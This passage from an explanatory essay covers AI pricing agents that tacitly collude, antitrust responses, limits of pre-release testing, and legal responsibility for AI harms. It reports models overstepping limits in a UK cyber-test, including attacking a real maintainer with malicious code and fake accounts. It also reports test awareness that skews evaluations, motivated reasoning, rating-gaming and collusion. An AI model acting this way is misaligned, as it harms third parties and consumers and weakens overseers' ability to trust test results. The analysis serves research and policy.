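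To find out why, the researchers searched the models' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 were about avoiding one. The reasons a model writes down may not be what drives its choices, so the researchers went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set the price again. It charged 0.039 more on average, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Inserting a sentence about undercutting instead lowered the price by almost as much. Avoiding price wars is therefore part of the explanation, though apparently a modest part.

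These models raised prices with some regard for how the rival might react, which the simple Q-learners perhaps did not do. The problem persists with better models. In February 2026 the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions, and the average price was 1.79, still well above 1.47. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes another form of the behaviour, in which agents that sold several goods divided the market between them. Fish and colleagues also mention an experiment by Andon Labs in which language models colluded by talking to one another.

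### Who else is in the market

Real competitors rarely use identical programs. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, mostly using the openly available model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to value long-term profits.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
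| One with less data about rivals' prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Some kinds of variety among pricing programs help keep prices down, but others don't. When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed, which kept the price up. Three sellers charged even more than two, although they took longer to reach that price. The result for five sellers is reassuring for crowded markets, at least over the length of these experiments, but less reassuring where buyers have only two sellers to choose from, such as two local petrol stations.

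The two teams' findings on patience differ slightly. Keppo and colleagues got competitive prices from two short-sighted agents. Fish and colleagues told their agents only that earlier profit is better than later profit, and the average price barely fell, from 1.689 to 1.685. The instruction was presumably too weak to lower prices much. Agents that received it even wrote about price wars more often.

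### Why price-fixing law has trouble with this

American and European law both forbid price-fixing, but only when firms act together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing without quite reaching an agreement. Neither law stops a petrol station from matching the price on the sign across the road, since a court can hardly order a firm to ignore its rivals' prices.

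This gap mattered less when people set prices, because people seldom keep prices high for long without talking to each other. Calvano and colleagues cite a survey of laboratory experiments which found that silent collusion was common between two human sellers, rare among three and almost unknown among four or more, though some later experiments gave less clear results. When four of their programs competed, the programs still made more than half of the possible gain. The programs sent no messages and had no instruction to collude, so an investigator would find no e-mail, meeting or plan.

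The owners may also be innocent. Fish and colleagues imagine a careful merchant who asks a chatbot whether it would lead her to collude. When they put that question to ChatGPT, the answer was no. She and her competitor could both act in good faith and still overcharge their customers.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors take the position that a firm remains liable for illegal pricing when an algorithm set the price. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said in 2026, "'The model did it' is not compliance." These statements address who is liable for an illegal arrangement, but they do not establish that two programs that learned separately have formed one. If anything, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's work makes that harder to establish, because without a threat between the programs there is even less that resembles an agreement.

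### When competitors share a vendor

Most of the lawsuits concern a different situation, in which competing firms buy pricing advice from the same software company. In these cases, courts can examine contracts and shared data, and they do not have to decide whether machines can form an agreement.

The best-known case is against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords supplied private data about their leases and that the software used it to recommend rents to all of them. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and would train its models only on private data at least a year old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), in the third quarter of 2026 the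 department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord, and a federal court let a group of states go ahead with claims against RealPage and three landlords.

Two hotel cases show which claims about shared pricing software courts may allow to proceed. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (August 2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of a claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The hotels had licensed the same pricing software, but they were free to reject its advice, and the claim before the court did not rest on the software pooling their confidential data. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, revived a similar claim against hotels in Atlantic City. Morrison Foerster explain that these hotels allegedly gave a common platform current private data, knowing that their competitors did the same, and then nearly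 always followed its recommendations. The Third Circuit decided only that the claim could proceed. In a criminal case, the government would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

Two states have passed laws that go further. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing tools that are used by two or more firms and draw on competitors' data. It forbids using such a tool as part of a conspiracy or coercing anyone to adopt its recommended price, and it lets claimants start a case with less evidence of conspiracy than before. New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only rented homes and bars landlords from setting rents on the advice of software that collects and analyses data from several landlords. California's law would still not clearly cover two shops that each train their own program and share nothing.

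### What might keep prices down

Courts and legislators have turned first to restricting data. Keppo and colleagues offer some support for this remedy, because collusion weakened when one seller knew less about the other's prices. But the settlement and the hotel cases concern private data, and the programs Calvano and colleagues built needed only the prices on display. Hiding those prices would hurt shoppers. Germany has required petrol stations to report every price change in real time since 2013 so that drivers can find the cheapest one.

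Regulators could try to keep sellers' pricing programs different, or break up pairs of programs that have learned to coordinate. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso swapped the programs' partners with learning switched off, a price index (0 for competitive, 1 for monopoly) fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Programs that keep learning would rebuild some coordination with their new partners, so the lower prices might last only months. Merger reviews seem a better way to keep programs different, since authorities already ask how many sellers will remain and could also ask whether they will all use the same kind of software.

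Calvano and colleagues propose that authorities demand a suspect program and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which would be impossible with a human manager. The later findings show that a regulator who looked for punishment might clear two programs that overcharge without it. Testing a single program against standard opponents might also miss the problem, because the average index against nine such opponents was only 0.16. The regulator would need to run both firms' programs against each other and look at the prices they settle on.

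With language models, the easiest remedy is to tell them not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions not to. A firm that deploys a model has little excuse for omitting such instructions, but it should also check the resulting prices, given how much small changes in wording have mattered.

The most radical proposal is to stop looking for an agreement. In 2018 the economist Harrington argued for a way to prohibit certain pricing programs because of what they do, whatever their owners intended. This would close the gap, but a judge would then need some way to tell a collusive price from one that is high for other reasons. The competitive price in the simulated market is known to be £1.47, but in a real market the judge would need evidence like that from Germany, where researchers had three years of prices from every station in the country and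 could compare stations with and without competitors.

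## What testing can and cannot foresee

An authority may run two pricing programs in a simulated market, and a developer may test an update before releasing it. Both hope that a limited number of trials will show how the software will behave in real use. How far they can rely on the results depends on how many trials they run and how closely the trials resemble real use.

### Ten thousand clean tests

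Suppose a developer tests a system 10,000 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that the system passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, she can rule out any failure rate that would have let the system pass every test less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Her 10,000 tests therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.03%.

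| Clean tests | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, even zero. One failure in the *n* tests would raise the limit to about 4.7/*n*. The tests also have to be independent, and 10,000 rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than one test.

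Typical test sets for language models contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while use after release reaches billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

### When use stops resembling the tests

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what the system will meet in use. A system might never fail on ordinary requests but fail on one in 100 of some unusual kind. If that kind makes up one request in 10,000 where the developer tests it, her 10,000 tests will contain about one such request, and she will almost certainly see no failure. If a new customer then uses the system where one request in 20 is of the unusual kind, the failure rate will be 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%, or 500,000 failures in a billion uses. This is above the 0.03% limit she calculated from her tests.

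Learning during use can have the same effect even when the system stays in the same setting, as happened when the customer-service agent began granting refunds to get high ratings.

Even after the fact, a failure rate depends heavily on what one counts. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed some relevant transcripts, including one that contained a fourth incident. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, a rate of one in 120 million. Both figures are correct, but neither is much use as a forecast.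 All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, in which the models were told they had no internet access when they did. Anyone who repeated that mistake should expect a rate far above one in 120 million.

### Forecasting a failure before it happens

Jones and colleagues found a way to learn more from tests that show no failure. A language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so a question that it answers safely once has some probability of getting a harmful answer another time. They call this the question's elicitation probability. They can measure it even when it is tiny, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful sentence.

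The most dangerous question in a large set tends to be worse than the most dangerous one in a small set, and the researchers found that it gets worse in a regular way. Write the highest probability as 10⁻ᵏ. Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, *k* shrinks by roughly the same factor. If *k* is 6 among 100 questions and 4 among 1,000, the factor is two-thirds, and the forecast continues like this:

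| Questions | *k* | Highest chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |

These numbers are invented, and the actual method fits a line through the ten highest scores in the test set. To check it, the team generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous substances, made forecasts from small samples and compared them with results from the remaining questions. When forecasting from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure, as were 72% of the forecasts across all the sample sizes they tried. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the average question.

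Those checks mostly used the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller, more realistic check, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and forecast whether any question would draw useful instructions more than half the time. Their forecasts were right in 75% of cases. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in practice.

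A margin of ten either way is wide, but the forecast is more useful than a test that shows only whether a failure occurred, and it lets a developer deal with a failure before it has happened to anyone. The method has two important limits. The team assumed that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, but they point out that attackers adapt and users find new purposes for a model. They also extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, so a forecast from thousands of tests to billions of uses depends on the same pattern continuing well beyond the range they tested.

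A more basic limit is that someone has to choose which behaviour to measure. In 2024, few developers would have thought to test whether a coding model would express admiration for Nazis.

### Matching a task to a system's abilities

Developers usually report a model's ability as its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks. A model that scores 80% fails one task in five, but a hospital cannot tell from that score whether the model will summarise its discharge notes correctly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) says that traditional scores predict individual cases poorly, and proposes rating tasks and models on the same scales.

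There are 18 scales, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of natural science and picking out relevant information. *Scales++* (2025), which builds on the method, used the language model GPT-4o to rate each task from 0 to 5 on most of these scales. Suppose the discharge notes need level 4 at picking out relevant information but only level 1 at arithmetic. If a model has succeeded at nearly everything up to level 3 on the first scale but at only half the tasks on level 4, the hospital should expect frequent failures, however good the model is at arithmetic. A separate program learns from many such results to estimate the chance of success on a new task, including tasks from benchmarks it has never seen.

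This is the right kind of information for a deployer to request, but it is reliable only if the ratings are sound, and a language model produces them. The forecast also covers only whether a system *can* do a task, and many of the failures in earlier sections involved systems that could have done better.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Forecasting is harder if a new ability can appear without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including arithmetic with several digits, on which scores stayed near chance for smaller models and then jumped for larger ones. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

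Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the way researchers scored the tasks. Suppose a model has to get all ten digits of a sum right to score a point:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
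| 99% | 90% |

The left-hand column can rise steadily from one model to the next while the right-hand column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Many of these jumps became gradual when partly correct answers received credit.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right about the scoring, but this only partly solves the developer's problem. A customer who needs a sum needs all ten digits to be correct, and a developer who wants advance warning has to know which partial score to watch. Such a score is easy to find for addition but much less obvious for a behaviour such as deceiving a supervisor.

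Developers still treat sudden change as possible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and dispositions might change suddenly with scale. Broad trends are easier to follow, though not very reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. That length has been doubling every few months, but AISI reports that the doubling has sped up and that recent models exceeded its earlier trends. AISI has also shown that measured ability depends on how much computing power the testers allow. A developer who tests with little computing power may therefore miss an ability that a customer using more will find.

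Tests can also become too easy to give any warning. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's reading of that report, the company's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate AI research had saturated, meaning that models did so well that the tests no longer distinguished between them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, later examined that part of the report with extensive access to unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

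### What people expect a model to get right

Most people decide whether to rely on a model by trying it on a few questions and generalising. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), collecting about 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of how people changed their expectations about one question after seeing the answer to another.

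People generalised about ability in consistent ways, which work quite well for judging other people. Someone who can solve a university physics problem can nearly always do simple arithmetic. Language models do not fit these patterns. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them. A good answer to a hard question had made people too confident that the model could answer an easier one, while weaker models gave them less reason for confidence.

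That study found a mismatch between a model's pattern of errors and what people expect, which a better average score does not by itself remove. So although the models it tested are old and newer ones make fewer silly mistakes, firms still have reason to be careful with the informal trials that often decide whether they buy a product.

### Asking the model

A developer could also ask a model what it would do. The best evidence on whether the answer can be trusted comes from an accident in July 2026, when AISI was testing hacking ability by having models retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately ran such tests under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off (*Incident Report*, 2026). In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to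 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and set up fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026) recreated the situation with a simulated internet to find out how much this mattered. When a task is too long for a model to take in at once, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 statements to that summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked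 it about the situation.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often continued in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that continuing would harm real people.

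The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. But a developer who relied on interviews would have badly misjudged Mythos 5. Its answers showed that it could recognise the harm, but this had little effect on what it did in the middle of a long task.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning favoured whatever conclusion let it finish the job. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models made about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the target was planted, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers think training may have rewarded this habit, but they had no access to the training process and call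 their evidence indirect.

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Two other models did so in 1% or less, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

Neither zero rules out future attacks. For the 300 runs of Opus 5.5, the 3/*n* rule allows a rate of up to 1%, or somewhat higher because the runs repeated the same 100 exercises. GPT-5.5 delivered no attacks in 500 runs, but unlike Opus 5.5 it sometimes developed and tested attacks on outsiders, and in its written reasoning it mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping. A model that holds back because an attack looks too difficult may go ahead when attacking becomes easier, and OpenAI's two later models did attack.

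### Models that notice the test

Tests can also understate misbehaviour because models can often detect when they are being tested. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it identifies a situation as a test, but misbehaves in 5% of other cases. If it identifies 80% of the developer's trials as tests but only 1% of real uses, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%, while customers will experience a rate of almost 5%. Running more trials would make the developer more confident in the 1% figure without correcting it.

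Something like this may have happened in the 100 exercises. Mythos 5's output mentioned a possible alignment test, meaning a test of its conduct, in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models attacked much less but were also much more aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say with confidence whether these models had improved or had just recognised that they were being tested.

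A model's awareness of being tested can also make a test overstate the risk, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, which they were, so its 32% figure may be too high. This only partly excuses the attacks, which went beyond its instructions. Models also mistake real settings for simulations, as Mythos 5 did in July. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation in 0.76% of real use by OpenAI staff.

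More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. In April 2026 AISI put an agent in a sealed environment and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still worked out the institute's name and identified one of its staff.

Anthropic's August report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's other review of that report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed the available evidence as a whole. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

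The review was fairly light and rested only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it, though it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. The reason for the verdict is uncomfortable. If a model is safe mainly because it is not very capable, each new model needs a new safety argument, and that argument would have to come from tests that models are getting better at recognising.

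### What a developer can know before release

A competent developer can now know most of the kinds of failure to look for. Systems are well documented flattering users, cheating on tasks, relying on shortcuts in the data and acting outside their instructions. She can also estimate how often a behaviour she has thought to measure will occur, perhaps to within a factor of ten, as long as the system stays the same and her customers use it much as she tested it.

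The July incident shows how much testing can miss. On 21 July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. A week later its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. So the testers knew that models would break rules to complete a task, but Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it had not anticipated the extent and severity of what the agents did. The tasks had been set up wrongly and had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more drastic methods. AISI added that it had not been clear before that models with alignment training needed to be told to leave real people alone in this way.

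This failure was not rare. At nine runs in 43, thirteen runs would have had a 95% chance of showing it at least once. Nobody had happened to combine an impossible task, a live internet connection and disabled filters with this model before. A larger number of ordinary tests would not have helped, whereas a small number in the right conditions would have, and it is much easier to name those conditions afterwards. (Whether a developer *should* have thought of them is partly a question for the law of negligence.)

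The behaviour of several interacting systems is even harder to foresee. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that, in a separate run, one agent posted its account details in public so that other agents on the same test could find them, and later left written instructions on how they should coordinate. Testing one agent at a time could not have shown what the others would do with those instructions. A developer can test several copies of her own system together, and test it alongside rival products already on sale, but she cannot test it alongside a rival's next version or agents whose memories will depend on customers they have not yet served.

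## Who is at fault when nobody foresaw the behaviour

Before the UK AI Security Institute's test went wrong in July 2026, the testers knew that models cheated, but they had not expected one to attack a stranger's software project. If the attack had done serious damage, the stranger would have wanted to know who was to blame and who should pay, and the answers could have been different. Philosophers have mostly argued about blame, while courts in negligence cases have to decide who pays.

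### The responsibility gap

Matthias gave the best-known argument that sometimes nobody is to blame. It has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for something only if she had control over it. She has to know the relevant facts and be able to choose between different actions in the light of them.
2. Nobody controls a machine without being able to predict what it will do.
3. If a machine learns in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
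4. So neither of them controls what it does there, and it would be unjust to hold either responsible.

The result is a responsibility gap: a machine causes harm and there is no person whom it would be fair to blame.

Matthias thinks that for ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who is responsible. It describes how the machine will behave, which transfers control to the operator. Someone who burns her house down with a candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

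The Mars vehicle shows how learning upsets this arrangement. In one version, a technician on Earth steers the vehicle by radio. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss as an accident. In the other version, the vehicle steers itself using records it has made of the ground it crossed. The technician gave no command that sent it into the hole. The programmer can argue that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on records it made after landing.

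The manufacturer of the office lifts likewise tells the executive who missed her meeting that it could not have predicted or prevented her half-hour wait, because the lifts had changed their own parameters since installation.

Matthias argues that a manufacturer's ability to predict how well its lifts will perform overall does not help to decide who is responsible for a particular error, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best does not guarantee that the error won't happen. He also does not think society can refuse such machines, because tasks like traffic control and planetary exploration are too complex for fixed programs.

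In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered, which would be a war crime if a human pilot did it. But the programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine is pointless if it cannot suffer. Sparrow argues that fighting justly requires somebody to answer for wrongful deaths, so armies should not use such weapons.

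### Releasing the machine is also an act

The argument is weakest at its second step, because a person can control a risk without being able to predict the outcome. The legal scholar Jonathan Cardi gives the example of two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. Neither could have predicted what would happen, but both chose to put other people in danger. Similarly, a manufacturer that cannot predict a particular wait still decides whether to sell lifts that learn by trial and error, and what to tell the buyer.

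Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote. He writes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is often the one that matters after harm has occurred.

Releasing an unpredictable machine is not always wrong. If the manufacturer tested the lifts well and warned the buyer, and the lifts save the tenants thousands of hours a year, the executive has simply been unlucky. It is not obvious that this leaves a responsibility gap that anyone needs to fill, since Matthias himself treats the loss of the radio-controlled vehicle as an accident. Peter Königs raises a similar doubt in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asking those who believe in the gaps to explain exactly when they occur and why they would be bad.

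Sparrow's case is harder because the machine bombs prisoners, which would be a grave wrong if a person did it, and "accident" seems the wrong word for that. But a commander who deploys a weapon knowing that it might do this has made a decision that others can judge. A responsibility gap remains only if that decision was reasonable, which is much harder to imagine for such a weapon than for a lift.

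### Paying without blaming, and duties taken on beforehand

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the law can separate them. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car injures someone while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim does not have to prove that anybody was careless. Strict liability for defective products is similar. These rules settle who pays for an accident, but a bereaved family may also want an explanation and an assurance that it will not happen again.

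Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci take this wider view in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Besides blame, they consider people's ability to explain their own conduct to one another, public officials' duty to account for their decisions, and what they call active responsibility, the duty to shape a system beforehand so that it avoids harm. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that our ordinary practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with such machines.

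Suppose a hospital installs a diagnostic system and appoints a doctor to review its errors every month, with the power to switch it off. If the system starts to miss one kind of tumour, she may not have been able to foresee that. But if she never did the reviews, she failed at something entirely within her control. This answers much of Matthias's argument, provided somebody assigns the duty in advance and gives her the time and authority to carry it out.

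### Blame for the nearest human

Such a duty can be unfair to a person who lacks the time or authority to carry it out. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator nearest to an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the operator may absorb the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology, even if the operator had little control over what the system did.

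In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little to address how people stop paying attention when a machine usually works without their help.

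Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, suggests slightly relaxing the standard of care for some deployers who oversee repetitive tasks, because people are bad at watching a system that seldom needs intervention, and frequent false warnings make them less alert.

In experiments, people sometimes blame the machine rather than the human. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* cites a study of human-robot teams in which an unexpected move by the robot made people hold the robot more accountable and its human teammate less. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described imaginary crashes in cars under shared control. When only the human or only the machine had made a mistake, people mainly blamed whichever it was. When both had, they blamed the human more. People therefore seem to blame a machine less when a human had a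 chance to intervene, which fits Elish's account.

In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a case about a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. Tesla had argued that the driver should have been paying attention. Rane writes that the jury found this unconvincing, but the jury rejected only the idea that the driver's carelessness excused Tesla altogether.

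### A harbour fire and an exploding lamp

Courts often dealt with accidents that happened in unexpected ways before learning machines existed. Only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, as in the case of the snail in the ginger beer, and four later cases show how courts apply this rule.

In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil in Sydney harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and did great damage. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the slipways, but in 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, decided that this did not make them liable for the fire.

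The owners of two other ships damaged in the same fire brought their own claim, on different evidence, and won. This time the Privy Council concluded that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small but real risk of fire. A reasonable person would not have ignored even a small risk, because stopping the leak would have been easy and letting the oil escape benefited nobody. Whether the fire was foreseeable thus depended on the evidence about what the engineer should have known. For AI, such evidence will often be the developer's test results.

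In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers had left an open manhole in Edinburgh unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went exploring with one of the lamps, which fell into the hole and caused an explosion that nobody could have expected. He was badly burned. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because a child playing with a paraffin lamp might obviously be burned, and it did not matter that the burns came about in a surprising way.

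It is not always so clear which harms are of the same kind. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a factory worker knocked a cover into a bath of extremely hot liquid. The splash hurt nobody. A minute or two later the cover reacted chemically with the liquid, which erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal treated an eruption as a different danger from a splash, so the burned man lost his case. If the judges had described the danger as "burns from hot liquid", he would probably have won, like the boy in Edinburgh.

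### A stove that comes on at night

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines an AI agent that runs a home's thermostats and kitchen appliances. One night, while the resident sleeps, the agent turns on the electric stove. Something flammable nearby catches fire, and she suffers burns and smoke inhalation. If she sues the developer in an American court, foreseeability can come up at three stages.

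**Duty.** A judge decides whether the developer owed the claimant a duty of care. The states differ widely here. According to Abungu, courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from this stage, and courts in Oregon in effect presume it. Judges in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but may set it aside for strong policy reasons. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case, so the developer can argue that nobody could have anticipated this particular failure in this particular home, and the judge may dismiss the claim before a jury hears it. Kentucky's courts moved away from this approach because judges were dismissing too many claims.

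**Breach.** A jury then decides whether the developer was careless. It considers how likely an injury was, how serious it might be and what precautions were available. American lawyers often use a formula that goes back to Judge Learned Hand in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss.

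Suppose the agent has a one in 50,000 chance of starting a fire in any given home in a year, and the average fire costs $1 million. The expected loss is $20 per home per year. A lock that keeps the stove off until somebody presses a button costs $5 a year, so leaving it out is careless. If the chance were only one in a million, the expected loss would be $1, and leaving out the lock would not be careless under the formula. The developer needs a rough probability for this calculation but does not need to know why the agent would turn on the stove.

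**Proximate cause.** Finally, the jury decides whether the injury is closely enough related to the danger that made the conduct careless, by asking whether it was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. A claim can fail here because the type of injury was unforeseeable, the chain of events was too strange, or the conduct did not foreseeably endanger the victim.

Much depends on how the lawyers describe what happened. With some invented details about the agent's reasoning, they could describe the fire in several ways:

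| Description of the harm | Should a reasonable developer have expected it? |
|---|---|
| An agent in charge of household appliances injures somebody | Yes |
| The agent turns on a source of heat while nobody is watching and starts a fire | Almost certainly |
| The agent mistakes a diary note about an early breakfast for an instruction, turns on the stove at 3 a.m. and sets fire to a tea towel | Probably not |

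The resident's lawyer will prefer one of the first two descriptions and the developer's lawyer the last. *Hughes* supports the resident's case. Fire is the obvious danger of an unattended stove, and the diary note, like the explosion in the manhole, is only how the harm came about. The first *Wagon Mound* decision would help the developer if the fire itself had been unforeseeable, for instance if the agent had controlled only a music player.

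American courts have also held that harm was foreseeable after some very odd chains of events. In one case that Abungu cites, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while workers were removing the taxi.

### Learning as an excuse

If the agent has been learning in the home for six months, the developer can also blame what it learned there. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, warned that courts might treat a system's experiences after release, which designers cannot know in advance, as a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. If judges accepted this argument, victims might have nobody to claim from. Scherer also saw a weakness in it, because people who design a learning system intend it to behave in ways they have not specified, even if they do not intend any particular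 act.

Herbosch thinks legal writers have exaggerated the problem. People can foresee that an AI system will make errors, and because existing systems have limited tasks, they can also foresee what sort of harm those errors will do. A diagnostic system may misread a scan, and a self-driving car may hit something. When nobody can check every output, the fault may lie in the decision to use the system or keep using it. A landlord who installs the home agent in 200 flats cannot watch every stove, but he can consider beforehand whether the agent should control stoves at all.

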